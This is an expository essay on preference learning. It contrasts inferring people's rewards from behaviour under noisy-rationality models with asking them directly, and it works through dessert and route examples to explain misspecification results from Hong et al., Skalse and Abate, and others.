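# Asking people what they want versus inferring it from an assumed model of their behaviour

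## Two ways to learn what someone wants

Preference learning is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how machines can learn what people want. A household robot has to learn whether its owner minds tracks on the rug, and a film service has to learn which films a subscriber would enjoy. Designers can try to write such preferences down in advance, but written instructions tend to fail in situations their authors didn't foresee. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat even a carefully written specification as no more than evidence about what its author meant. The machine has to learn the rest from people, either by inferring their preferences from what they do or by asking them.

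A machine can easily observe people without interrupting them, because they leave records of their behaviour everywhere. But to infer preferences from that behaviour, it must assume something about how preferences lead to behaviour, and the assumption may be false. Asking takes up a person's time and patience. It also depends on such an assumption, though less obviously, because an answer is itself behaviour that the machine has to interpret.

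### Rewards and behavioural models

Researchers usually represent what someone wants as a reward function, which assigns higher numbers to the outcomes or actions the person prefers. For the household robot, it might be a weighted sum, with one weight for reaching the door, another for staying off the rug and a third for keeping the rug clean. Learning what the owner wants then means finding the weights.

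*The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* points out that no type of data lets us observe a reward function directly. Any method of learning rewards therefore has to assume some relation between the reward and the data a machine can record. This assumption is the behavioural model, which describes how a person's preferences produce their actions, choices or answers.

The simplest behavioural model is that people always take the best option open to them. It breaks at the first lapse. Someone who picks tea on most mornings and coffee on a few cannot be picking the better drink every time, unless the two are exactly tied. So most researchers allow for noise, and the standard way to do it is noisy rationality (also known as Boltzmann rationality), in which people choose better options more often, with a probability proportional to the exponential of the option's value. With two options,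 A and B, the formula is

P(A) = exp(β·V(A)) / [exp(β·V(A)) + exp(β·V(B))]

where V is the value of an option to the person and β measures how closely their choices follow it. At β = 0 they choose by coin toss. As β grows, they come ever nearer to choosing the best option every time. Statisticians know the two-option form as the Bradley–Terry model, after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who presented it in 1952 as a way to turn the results of paired comparisons into scores. A close relative of it produces the ratings of chess players.

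Only the difference between the two values matters in this formula, since adding the same amount to both doesn't change the probability. The scale is also arbitrary, because doubling every value and halving β gives the same predictions. It is convenient to fix β at 1 and measure value in units of the noise. The person is then equally likely to choose either option when the difference is 0, and chooses the better one 73 percent of the time when it is 1 and 88 percent when it is 2.

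This formula, noisy rationality, became standard partly out of habit, since psychologists and economists had used it for decades. Jeon and colleagues also derive it from a weaker premise. If all that is known about a person is that their choices come, on average, within some margin of the best available, then noisy rationality is the distribution that adds the least further information. That is a reason to start from it when nothing else is known about the person, but it doesn't show that the formula is true of anyone in particular. It remains the default, and *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies it to demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and the pressing of an off switch.

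A machine with a model of how someone behaves can use it to infer what they want, which is called reward inference. For each candidate reward function, the machine computes how probable the recorded behaviour would be if that candidate were the true one, then weights the result by how plausible the candidate was beforehand. This gives an updated probability for each candidate. When the behaviour is a sequence of actions, such as a drive across town, researchers call the method inverse reinforcement learning, because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a given reward and finds the behaviour that earns it.

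Instead of watching a person's behaviour, a machine can use a preference query, which means showing the person two or more options and asking which they prefer. An observer has to take whatever behaviour occurs, but a questioner can choose what to ask and skip the pairs on which every plausible reward function agrees. Learning in which the learner picks the data to request, usually the data it expects to be most informative, is called active learning. The learner can also choose the form of the request. In the environments that Jeon and colleagues tried, asking for a demonstration was best early on, when the machine had little information, and asking for comparisons was best later, for fine adjustment.

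### Cake, fruit and two kinds of error

Take a person who can have cake or fruit after dinner and who takes cake on 7 evenings out of 10. Under noisy rationality the odds of cake are exp(V(cake) − V(fruit)), so the difference in value that best fits the record is the logarithm of the odds:

V(cake) − V(fruit) = ln(7/3) = 0.85

A machine that does this person's shopping on the strength of that estimate buys cake.

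Now suppose that the sight of cake at the end of a long day tempts the person regardless of how much they value it, and that this temptation adds 1.5 to cake's side of the formula. The evening choices then reflect the true difference plus 1.5. Since this sum must equal 0.85, the true difference is 0.85 − 1.5 = −0.65. The machine inferred that this person prefers cake, but they prefer fruit and would choose it on about two evenings in three without the temptation.

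More evenings do not correct this error. The standard error of the estimate, which measures how far chance is likely to throw it off, is 1/√(n·p·(1−p)), where n is the number of evenings and p the share on which the person takes cake. With 10 evenings it is about 0.69, which gives a 95 percent interval of roughly −0.5 to 2.2. That interval includes zero, so a careful analyst would still allow that fruit might be the favourite. With 1,000 evenings and cake on 700 of them, the standard error falls to about 0.07 and the interval runs from 0.71 to 0.98, with zero twelve standard errors away. The extra evenings have led the analyst to rule out fruit, which is the true favourite.

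Sampling error comes from having too few observations, and it shrinks with the square root of their number. Misspecification error arises when no setting of the model's parameters matches the true process. The shopping machine's model has a parameter for the difference in value but none for temptation, so it counts all of the cake's pull as value. The resulting error is 1.5 after ten evenings and still 1.5 after a thousand. Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* makes the same distinction between misspecification and overfitting, in which a model fits the noise in a small sample, since misspecification can do damage even when there is plenty of data.

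The error can also be hard to detect. The wrong model reproduces the evening choices perfectly, predicting cake 70 percent of the time, so testing it on more evenings would not expose the error. The model fails when the situation changes. If the person orders dessert at noon, with no cake in sight, the model still predicts cake 70 percent of the time, but the person orders it about 34 percent of the time. Steinhardt proposes trusting an inferred quantity only as far as it predicts well across many different situations, including ones unlike those that supplied the data.

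Adding a temptation parameter would make the model correct, but the machine still couldn't infer what the person wants from the evening record alone, because the record determines only the sum of the true difference and the temptation. A difference of 0.85 with no temptation fits it exactly as well as a difference of −0.65 with a temptation of 1.5, and so does every pair in between with the same sum. The machine needs another kind of behaviour to tell them apart.

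*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a simulated person who walks through a small grid of streets to find a meal on three occasions. Twice they end up at a doughnut shop. The other time they take a long detour to a vegetarian café that keeps them away from the doughnuts. A model without temptation treats the detour as noise and infers that they prefer doughnuts. The paper also tests a model that represents temptation as hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to discount future rewards steeply at first and then more gradually. Someone who discounts this way might take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. This model can explain the detour as the person avoiding a place where they expect to give in, and it gives a probability of 0.59 that they prefer the café.

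That is a slight lean, and it depends on how much random noise the model assumes beforehand; with less noise, the probability rises. Only 54 percent of 50 human judges who saw the same three walks also chose the café, and Evans and colleagues want a better standard than human guesses. Still, the case shows that a person's most frequent choice may not be the one they prefer, and that one revealing choice can be stronger evidence than two ordinary ones.

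A misspecified model may also be unable to explain the data. Steinhardt and Evans simulated the inference for Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it to the last. A perfectly rational person would do the work on the first day or never. After six days of delay, a model that assumes rationality plus noise puts the probability that she doesn't care about the task close to 1. When she then does it, the estimate returns to about where it started, because the model can only explain her behaviour as largely random. The inference shows neither that she cares nor that she procrastinates. A model that allows for hyperbolic discounting never makes it nearly certain that she doesn't care.

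Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that all the usual behavioural models, including noisy rationality, are misspecified for humans. *Human irrationality* (2021) uses simulations to compare inference with the correct model of a person's bias against inference that always assumes noisy rationality. The harm from using the wrong model was much larger than the differences between biases. A short-sighted person, for example, is not especially hard to learn from if the model accounts for their short-sightedness. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, find that even very mild misspecification can produce very large errors in the inferred reward.

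Still, a wrong model doesn't always lead to a wrong decision. If the temptation had been 0.5 instead of 1.5, the true difference would have been 0.35, and the machine would have been right to buy cake. In this example, the machine makes the right purchase whenever the temptation is below 0.85, but the evening record doesn't show whether it is.

When a machine maximises an inferred reward, that reward is a proxy objective, a measurable or learned target used in place of what the person wants. The harder the machine optimises the proxy, the more any gap between the two can matter. Researchers call this problem over-optimisation.

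### What an answer is worth

The machine could ask the person what they want. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) observes that a complete picture of someone's preferences takes a lot of effort to collect and is mostly unnecessary for choosing well, so the machine should weigh the effort of each question against how much the answer would improve its decision.

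Decision theorists measure that improvement by the value of information: the expected value of the best decision after an answer, minus the expected value of the best decision now. Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, use it to choose questions for recommender systems. For a question q with possible answers r, it is

VOI(q) = Σ P(r)·[value of the best decision given r] − [value of the best decision now]

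where the sum runs over the answers and each decision's value is an average over what the machine still doesn't know. A question is worth asking when this number exceeds its cost.

In the kitchen example, suppose the shopping machine allows for temptation. It gives a probability of 0.8 to there being none, which makes cake better than fruit by 0.85, and 0.2 to a temptation of 1.5, which makes cake worse by 0.65. If fruit is valued at zero, buying cake is worth 0.8 × 0.85 − 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.55 on average, so without asking, the machine should buy cake. With a perfectly reliable answer from the person, it would buy cake in the first case and fruit in the second, for an average of 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.68. The answer is therefore worth 0.68 − 0.55 = 0.13, and the machine should ask if the nuisance of the question is less than that.

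Real answers are less reliable, and the value of asking falls quickly as reliability drops. If the person names their true preference 90 percent of the time, the question is worth about 0.05. At 80 percent it is worth nothing, because the machine would buy cake whatever the person said. An answer of "fruit" would raise the probability of temptation from 0.2 to 0.5, and at 0.5 cake is still the better purchase by 0.10.

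Yet the answer would carry about 0.18 bits of information. A machine that chose questions by how much they teach it about the person would ask this one, while a machine that chose them by their effect on the decision would not. Vendrov and colleagues object to choosing questions by information gain because often only a small part of what a system could learn about a user affects what it should recommend. Many systems use information gain anyway because it is usually easier to compute. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) uses it for robots, subtracting a penalty from the information each question offers and stopping when even the best question scores below zero.

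Two questions at 80 percent reliability, with independent errors, can be worth asking even though one is not. If both answers are "fruit", the probability of temptation rises to 0.8 and the machine changes its purchase, which makes the pair worth about 0.06. A machine that considers only one question at a time misses this gain because it never asks the first. Vendrov and colleagues call this usual rule myopic but adopt it because it is much simpler than planning a whole sequence of questions. The same weighing is now used in assistants built on language models. *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of such systems by Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), describes the assistant as choosing at each moment whether to stay silent, ask, offer help or act, with the burden of a question counted against its benefit.

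The value of information depends on the behavioural model too, so a misspecified model can also make a machine stop asking too early. After ten evenings, the earlier machine, whose model leaves out temptation, is still uncertain enough to calculate that a perfectly reliable answer would be worth about 0.04. After a thousand evenings, it calculates a value of effectively zero and stops asking, even though one honest answer would have shown that it was buying the wrong dessert. Whether an uncertain machine should defer to a person, and for how long, depends on the same quantity.

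### Answers are behaviour too

A machine that asks people what they want still needs a model of how they choose their answers, because an answer is a choice rather than a direct reading of the person's reward function. Vendrov and colleagues include such a response model in their definition of the problem. It gives the probability that a person with given preferences would give a given answer. They consider two response models, of which one is noiseless and the other is noisy rationality under a different name.

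Jeon and colleagues generalise the point by treating nearly everything a person does in front of a robot as a choice from a set of options. The robot can interpret the choice once it knows the options and what each would mean for its own movements. A person who switches the robot off has chosen between pressing the button and letting it carry on. A demonstration is a choice among all the routes the person could have shown, and an instruction is a choice among the things they could have said. "Do not go into the water" is consistent with standing still, but a person who wanted the robot to stand still would have said so, and the robot can work that out only by considering what else they might have said. Praise and blame need interpreting in the same way, because people reward and punish a robot by comparison with what they expected of it. A direct comparison between two options is the simplest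 case, and its formula is the one used earlier to infer a preference for cake from seven evenings of cake.

The wording and timing of a question therefore matter. If the person is asked which dessert they prefer while the cake is on the table, the same temptation of 1.5 may affect the answer. They would then say "cake" 70 percent of the time, and a thousand such answers would mislead the machine exactly as a thousand evenings did. Asking at noon may remove the temptation but introduce another bias, such as a wish to appear disciplined. If that wish adds 1.5 in favour of fruit for a person who actually prefers cake by 0.85, their answers will favour fruit by 0.65, and the machine will make the opposite mistake.

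Asking people what they want often requires weaker assumptions than inferring it from their behaviour. When a machine learns from a demonstration, it has to guess which options the person was choosing among, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can spoil the inference. A question states the options. An observer also has to get right what the person knew and what they were planning. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A machine that assumes the person knew it was closed would infer that they like walks. Asking the person whether they want coffee avoids that assumption. The questioner can also ask again at another time and in different words, and check whether the answers agree. Asking still assumes that people understand the question and that nothing large and systematic biases their answers. This is a much weaker assumption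 than a theory of how people plan, but it is still about psychology and can be wrong.

Both routes also require an assumption about what counts as wanting something. The cake example stipulates that temptation is not part of what the person wants. Someone could reply that a person who takes cake seven times in ten wants cake, and that calling this temptation is moralising. That reply is harder to defend in a case from Evans and colleagues, in which a person smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still miss what they value. Most people would probably side with the wish, but a machine could not learn to do so from either the record of cigarettes or the person's recorded answer. Somebody has to decide whether the behaviour or the stated wish counts. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* is right that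 methods of this kind rest on assumptions about ethics as well as psychology.

Researchers have tested both methods in eight settings. In mathematical work, they have studied how far a small flaw in the behavioural model can distort the inferred reward, and whether a machine could learn people's biases along with their preferences. They use the off-switch game, a small formal model of a robot and its owner, to study when doubt about the owner's wishes gives the robot a reason to defer. With robots that choose their own questions, and with assistants that must either ask or guess, the issue is whether an answer is useful enough to justify the effort of giving it. Language-model training relies heavily on the answers themselves, since a network fitted to people's comparisons becomes the target of further training, and some researchers now replace the respondents with simulated ones. Asking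 is hardest to defend in the eighth setting, where people form the preference while answering the question.

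## How far a small modelling error distorts the inferred reward

In the cake example, the inferred value was off by 1.5, exactly the size of the temptation that the model lacked. A temptation half as strong would have caused half the error. If inference always worked like that, an imperfect behavioural model would be tolerable, because every improvement to it would bring the inferred reward closer to the true one. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, find that inference does work this way under fairly mild conditions. Skalse and Abate (2024) find that it need not, however small the error in the model. The two papers' theorems don't contradict each other, because they define similarity between rewards differently and make different assumptions about which rewards a person might have.

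### A nearly correct model and a very wrong reward

Hong and colleagues measure how far a behavioural model is from the real person using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the logarithm of the ratio between an action's real probability and its probability under the model, averaged over the actions the person really takes. The divergence is zero when the model is exact. For the cake-eater it is 0.27, because they take cake on 70 percent of evenings while the model, given their true preference for fruit, predicts 34 percent.

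Theorem 2 of their paper shows that in tasks with continuous actions, such as steering, an arbitrarily small error in the behavioural model can badly distort the inferred reward. For any model, any set of recorded actions and any divergence above zero, there is a possible person who stays within that divergence of the model in every situation and under every reward, and whose most likely actions are the recorded ones, but whose reward the machine infers with a large error. The squared error is more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards.

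The proof relies on the fact that probability density can be very high over an interval so narrow that its total probability is still tiny. Suppose actions are numbers between 0 and 1 and the model spreads them evenly. Suppose also that, under one reward, the person is a thousand times likelier than the model predicts to act within an interval a billionth wide around one recorded action. They would still act there only once in a million attempts, so the divergence is about 0.000006. But if the record contains that action, anyone who knew of the quirk would count it as thousand-to-one evidence for that reward. The machine's model omits the quirk, so the machine infers a different reward. In Hong and colleagues' example, the quirk appears only when the true reward parameter is almost 0, and the machine infers a value close to 1, at the other end of the range.

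They call this construction adversarial, which is fair, because the proof starts with the recorded actions and then builds a person around them, with a separate quirk at each one. Each recorded action is the peak of that person's distribution, but the peak is so narrow that they would almost never act there. It is hard to think of a human bias with this shape. Theorem 2 rules out a guarantee that covers every conceivable person, but it doesn't establish how well inference works for people who are likely to exist.

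### When a better model gives a better reward

For smoother kinds of behaviour, Hong and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error, their Theorem 3:

E[‖θ̃ − θ*‖²] ≤ (2/c) · D

θ* stands for the true reward parameters, θ̃ for the inferred ones, and D for the average divergence between the person's true behaviour and the assumed behaviour. The expectation averages over the records the person might produce, so a single unusual record no longer matters. D counts only the situations the person gets into under their true reward.

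The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. For both the real person and the model, the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against the reward parameters, must curve downwards everywhere with a curvature of at least c. A sharp curve limits the error in the inferred parameters, because wrong parameters make the observed actions noticeably less probable. If the curve is almost flat, a wide range of parameters fits nearly as well, and 2/c is very large.

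Applied to preferences, the condition means roughly that an action that loses its appeal as a parameter rises can't regain it as the parameter rises further. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues found a three-by-three grid in which this plausible-sounding condition fails. From the centre square, moving up is worth θ or 10 − θ, whichever is larger. Up is therefore the best move when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6, so a person who moves up might have a very low θ or a very high one.

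The dessert example shows that Theorem 3 is useful when the model is already good. Suppose the true difference in value between cake and fruit lies between −1 and 1, and the person still takes cake 70 percent of the time. If the temptation is only 0.1, the theorem limits the error to about 0.11, just above the actual error of 0.1. With the original temptation of 1.5, the limit is about 2.75. The range of possible answers is only 2 wide, so this limit gives no information.

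Hong and colleagues also work out D for two biases, short-sightedness and false beliefs about how the world responds to one's actions. Short-sightedness means too low a discount rate, the factor between 0 and 1 by which a person multiplies a reward's value for each step of waiting. In both cases D is at most proportional to the size of the bias, but the multipliers are large. With five actions, a maximum reward of 3 and a discount rate of 0.98, the settings of their grid experiments, the multiplier for false beliefs is 75,000. The proof shows that the reward error vanishes as the bias does, but for biases of a realistic size one has to look at experiments.

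### Gridworlds and a lunar lander

The simplest experiments used three small grids with a goal worth 3, a nearer waypoint worth 1, and patches of lava that trap whoever enters them. Moves went astray 30 percent of the time. The machine had to infer what the goal was worth. Some simulated people underestimated how often their moves would go astray and headed for the goal when the waypoint was the sensible choice. Others were short-sighted and settled for the waypoint too readily, which made the goal look less valuable. The error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the divergence between assumed and actual behaviour, without sudden jumps.

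Hong and colleagues then ran tests in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad. The unknown was the pad's horizontal position. They simulated pilots who misjudged how strongly the engines would push them sideways, and pilots whose training had stopped early. Again, small divergences between the assumed model and the pilots' behaviour went with small errors in the inferred position.

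Hong and colleagues collected flights from 10 people to test a bias that nobody had designed, and trained one network to imitate the pooled flights. The people tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers then gave the machine a behavioural model that mixed near-perfect piloting with this imitation, and raised the imitation's share step by step. The inferred position improved as the share rose.

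These results are encouraging, but the tasks make inference easy because each has only one unknown number, within a known range. The experiment treated the ten pilots as one average pilot, so it can't show what happens when a model fits the average pilot but not an individual one. The models also improved by moving straight towards the truth, which may not happen when a psychologist adds one bias to a model and leaves out another.

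### Rewards that recommend the same behaviour

Skalse and Abate object to the squared distance itself. A machine that will act on a reward function needs it to put ways of behaving in the right order. Doubling every number in a reward function leaves that order unchanged, yet the distance between the two versions may be huge. A very small reward function and its negative are a tiny distance apart, although they put ways of behaving in opposite orders.

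Besides rescaling, two changes to a reward function leave its ranking of behaviour unchanged. Potential shaping moves reward between earlier and later steps so that, after discounting, the gains and losses cancel. The other change alters what the different outcomes of an action are worth while keeping their average the same. Skalse and Abate's STARC distance first removes these differences by replacing each reward function with the smallest one that these two changes can produce. It then scales both results to length one and takes half the ordinary distance between them. The distance is 0 if two rewards rank all behaviour identically and 1 if their rankings are opposite. Almost all pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart, which means they are roughly unrelated. A small distance guarantees that optimising one reward instead of the other loses at most a small share of the gap in reward between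 the best and worst behaviour, while a large distance means that the loss can be large.

Squared error and STARC distance can disagree in the dessert example. When the temptation is 0.5 and the machine is right to buy cake, the squared error is 0.25 but the STARC distance is 0. When the temptation is 0.86, the true difference between the desserts is about −0.01. The STARC distance is then 1, the maximum, although buying the wrong dessert makes almost no difference to this person. This is a weakness of STARC, which ignores scale. In its defence, a machine can't safely infer how much someone cares from noisy choices, because a person who chooses almost at random may be indifferent or may be careless.

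Using this distance, Skalse and Abate call a behavioural model robust to a given kind of error if the inferred reward stays within a chosen distance of the true one, whatever reward the person has. Noisy rationality is robust to any error in its temperature, β, because a wrong β changes only the scale of the inferred reward, not the ranking.

Skalse and Abate's 2022 paper gives a second reason to assume noisy rationality. A machine that makes this assumption will still identify the best course of action, whatever pattern the person's mistakes follow, as long as the person takes every action some of the time and the best action more often than any other. The tempted cake-eater fails this condition because they choose the worse dessert most often. The stricter assumption that people always act optimally isn't robust to any misspecification.

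The 2024 results are bleak for errors other than a wrong temperature. Theorem 2 of that paper shows that a model is robust to small changes in behaviour only if rewards that are far apart always produce behaviour that is far apart. No continuous model has this property (Theorem 3), and noisy rationality is continuous. For example, a very small reward and its negative both make the person choose almost at random, so the behaviour is nearly identical even though the rankings are opposite. Excluding small rewards doesn't help, because adding the same large potential-shaping term to both makes them large while leaving the behaviour nearly identical and the rankings opposite.

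### A slightly wrong discount rate

Theorem 4 concerns an error that most designers would consider minor. Skalse and Abate explain it with a tiny environment in which a person can reach a destination directly or by way of another place. They use symbols for the amounts, but numbers make the mechanism easier to follow.

Suppose someone with a discount factor of 0.90 can go home directly, which is worth 1 to them, or through a market, where the first leg is worth 2 and the second is worth 0. The market route is worth 2 + 0.90 × 0 = 2, which is 1 more than the direct route, so if they are noisily rational, they choose it 73 percent of the time.

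Suppose the machine has the correct value for the direct route but assumes a discount rate of 0.95. From the 73 percent, it calculates that the market route must be worth 2, then searches for values of the two legs that give this total. The true values fit, but so do −36 for the first leg and 40 for the second, because −36 + 0.95 × 40 = 2. Watching this person for longer can't separate the two candidates. At the person's real discount rate, however, the false candidate makes the market route worth −36 + 0.90 × 40 = 0, which is less than going straight home. If the machine settles on the false candidate, it has inferred a reward under which this person should avoid the route they prefer.

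With the correct rate of 0.90, there would still be many candidate pairs, such as −34 and 40. But all of them would make the market route worth 2 at that rate, so the choice between them wouldn't affect the decision. The ambiguity is harmful here because the assumed rate is wrong.

The problem remains when the error is smaller. If the machine assumes 0.91, legs worth −180 and 200 have the same effect. If it assumes 0.901, legs worth −1,800 and 2,000 do. Skalse and Abate prove that some such reward exists for any error in the discount rate, in any environment where actions make a difference, and that the resulting STARC distance can reach 0.5 or come arbitrarily close to it. This holds for optimal behaviour, for noisy rationality and, they expect, for almost any model with ordinary exponential discounting. In their 2022 paper, they had supposed that nearly correct rates would give nearly correct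 rankings. Estimates of how steeply people discount the future cover a fairly wide range, so a machine is unlikely to have the rate exactly right.

Theorem 5 does the same for errors about how the environment works. For example, a person on a slippery floor who tries to go right may move straight right, up and right, or down and right, with equal probability. One reward function gives them 1 for each of these moves. Another gives them −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal move, which also averages 1. With matching values for the other directions, the two functions produce identical behaviour on the slippery floor. On a floor with good grip, where people move in the direction they intend, going right is better under one function and going left is better under the other. A machine that watches the person on the slippery floor but assumes good grip has no way to choose between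 the two functions. Even a slight error about a single action in a single place is enough to break the guarantee.

### Why the two papers disagree

Hong and colleagues prove that a small error in the discount rate does limited harm, while Skalse and Abate prove that such an error can do almost any amount of harm. The market example shows how both results can be true.

A machine that assumes a discount rate of 0.95 predicts the same behaviour from legs worth 2 and 0 as from legs worth −36 and 40, and from everything on the line between them. The curve in Hong and colleagues' condition is therefore flat along that line, so there is no positive c and Theorem 3 doesn't apply. They exclude such cases by assuming that exactly one reward fits the data best. They admit that this assumption is rather strong, but they regard uniqueness as a separate problem from misspecification. Skalse and Abate reply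 that the assumption fails in most real cases. I think their stronger point is that the two problems interact, as in the market example, where the ambiguity only becomes dangerous once the discount rate is wrong.

The papers also consider different kinds of guarantee. Theorem 3 concerns the average record from a person with one given reward. Skalse and Abate want a guarantee that holds for every reward a person could have, so a single bad pair of rewards is enough to break it, even if a machine would rarely encounter that pair. They don't estimate how often it would.

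The effect of a modelling error depends heavily on which rewards are possible. If a designer knows that each leg of the market trip is worth between −10 and 10, the false candidates in the example are ruled out. A discount rate that is wrong by 0.05 can then shift the value of the market route by at most 0.5, which isn't enough to overturn a lead of 1. Hong and colleagues' experiments have such restrictions built in, since a machine that infers only the position of a landing pad has no separate legs of a trip to trade off. Skalse and Abate accept that restrictions could remove some of their negative results. Their 2022 paper gives the example of a reward attached to a single step, where the discount rate no longer affects which behaviour is best. But the restriction has to be true, because a machine that caps the value of the second leg at 10 can't find the right reward if this person values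 it at 40.

A designer who needs to learn a few weights, each with its own visible effect on behaviour, therefore has some reason, based on Hong and colleagues' results, to expect that a better behavioural model will yield a more accurate reward. A designer who fits a large neural network as the reward function has no such reason, because the network can represent the troublesome pairs. Hong and colleagues warn that someone who relies on Theorem 3 when its conditions fail could get catastrophically bad inferences without knowing it.

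### Options the person never had

Both analyses assume that the machine knows what the person could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) drops that assumption. In its opening example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one they notice, though a cheaper packet with more peanuts is on the same shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two infers that they like flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

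The same mistake can reverse the inferred preference in the dessert example, even without temptation. Suppose the fruit bowl was empty on five of the ten evenings, so the person had to take cake. On the other five, they took cake twice and fruit three times. The true difference in value is ln(2/3) = −0.41, which favours fruit. A machine built to assume that both desserts were always available counts seven cakes out of ten and infers a difference of ln(7/3) = 0.85, which favours cake.

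Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in four simulated grids with lava and a goal. They gave the simulated person one set of possible routes and had the robot assume another. They then measured regret, which is how much worse the robot did, by the person's true reward, than if it had known the real options. Median regret was zero for every kind of mistake they tried, so the typical error was harmless. When the best route was open to the person and the robot knew of it, the mistakes cancelled out, because the robot did 0.04 worse on average when it assumed too few options and 0.04 better when it assumed too many.

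The damage was concentrated in cases where the person's actual routes only partly overlapped with the routes the robot assumed, and the best route was one the person didn't have. The average regret in these cases was 2.06 and the worst was 24.7. In one example, the person had only two poor routes and took the one that crossed slightly less lava. The robot assumed that shorter routes with less lava had been available, so it inferred that the person wanted a long walk through as much lava as possible, when they wanted the opposite.

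Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err on the side of assuming too many options, because this makes the worst kind of mismatch less likely. That seems sensible given their average results, but it isn't always safe. The robot in the peanut example went wrong because it assumed too many options. A preference query avoids this problem, as long as the person takes in all the options it lists.

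### Using the reward somewhere new

A machine infers a person's reward so that it can act in situations other than the one where it watched them. If it only had to act in that situation, it could copy them. Some new environments can turn even a slight difference between the inferred reward and the true one into a large loss in performance. Without knowing the new environment, Hong and colleagues can't put an upper limit on that loss, so they measure error in the reward's parameters instead.

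A small error in the inferred reward can grow through repetition. Suppose a household robot's owner loses 0.05 for every step the robot spends in the hall, but the robot has inferred that they gain 0.05. In the first house, the robot passes through the hall once per trip, so the error is 0.1 per trip. In the next house, it can stay in the hall indefinitely. With a discount factor of 0.98, staying forever multiplies the value of one step by 50. The robot therefore stays, expecting a total gain of 2.5, and the owner loses 2.5. Optimisation makes the error worse by leading the robot to the place that the inferred reward overrates. The same happens when language models are trained against a learned proxy.

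The machine can also go wrong without any misspecification. If it assumes the correct discount rate of 0.90 in the market example, legs worth −34 and 40 fit the person's behaviour as well as the true 2 and 0. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that this kind of ambiguity is harmless under the standard behavioural models as long as the machine uses the reward in the environment where it learned it. But suppose that in a new town the road beyond the market is impassable one day in ten, and on those days the person stays at the market. The true value of the market route is still 2, but the false candidate puts it at −34 + 0.9 × 0.90 × 40 = −1.6, so the machine sends the person straight home. A change of starting point is harmless, but Skalse and Abate had already shown in their 2022 paper that none of the standard models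 can guarantee a correct ranking after a change in the discount rate or in the workings of the environment, even when the model is exactly right.

*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes the usual way to narrow the candidates, which is to fix the reward of one reference action in each situation. Fixing the second leg of the market trip at 0 leaves only the true reward because that leg really is worth 0. Had it been worth 40, fixing it at 0 would have left a false reward that fitted the data just as well. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that under a wrong behavioural model its procedure still yields a well-defined reward, but not necessarily the person's own.

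Watching the person in more than one environment requires less guesswork. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that the inferred reward will transfer if the environments differ enough in how actions lead to outcomes, even though the machine can't determine the reward completely. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows for a person who is slightly mistaken about the task, and finds that the learned reward then transfers about as well as the person's own behaviour does. It assumes that the person acts in every environment as if a single reward close to the true one were correct. The behaviour of someone with a different discount rate would generally fit a different reward in each environment, so the result doesn't answer Theorem 4.

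*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites both groups as evidence that inference is brittle, but that is only part of what Hong and colleagues found. It proposes training a machine on behaviour from tasks whose rewards are already known, so that nobody has to write a behavioural model by hand.

A question can distinguish the true reward from the false candidate, as a second environment can. At the start of the market trip, the machine could ask the person whether they would rather go to the market and stay there or go straight home. Under the true reward, staying at the market is worth 2 and going home is worth 1, so they would probably choose the market. Under the false candidate, staying there is worth −34, so hardly anyone would choose it. If the person says "the market", that answer separates the two rewards, which a lifetime of watching the original trip could not do, as long as they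 answer a hypothetical question the way they would act.

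## Learning people's biases instead of assuming them

Most of the errors described so far came from a behavioural model that somebody wrote down and got wrong. A machine might instead learn the model, using the same records of behaviour to infer both what a person wants and how they go wrong in pursuing it. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that no amount of behaviour is enough on its own to determine both, so the practical question is how little else the machine needs.

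### Five explanations for the same desserts

Armstrong and Mindermann split a person into a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner is a behavioural model that includes all the person's reasoning, habits and biases. To make the machine's task easier, they assume it is given what the person would do in every situation, so it only has to infer which planner and reward function produced that behaviour.

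Take a person who always eats fruit at noon and cake in the evening. At least five pairs fit.

| Planner | Reward | What a machine would serve to maximise that reward |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the better dessert at noon, gives in to cake in the evening | Fruit 1, cake 0 | Fruit both times |
| Always takes the better dessert | 1 for fruit at noon and for cake in the evening, otherwise 0 | Fruit at noon, cake in the evening |
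| Always takes the worse dessert | −1 for fruit at noon and for cake in the evening, otherwise 0 | Cake at noon, fruit in the evening |
| Follows a fixed habit, whatever the desserts are worth | 0 for everything | Anything |
| Takes the worse dessert at noon, gives in to cake in the evening | Fruit −1, cake 0 | Cake both times |

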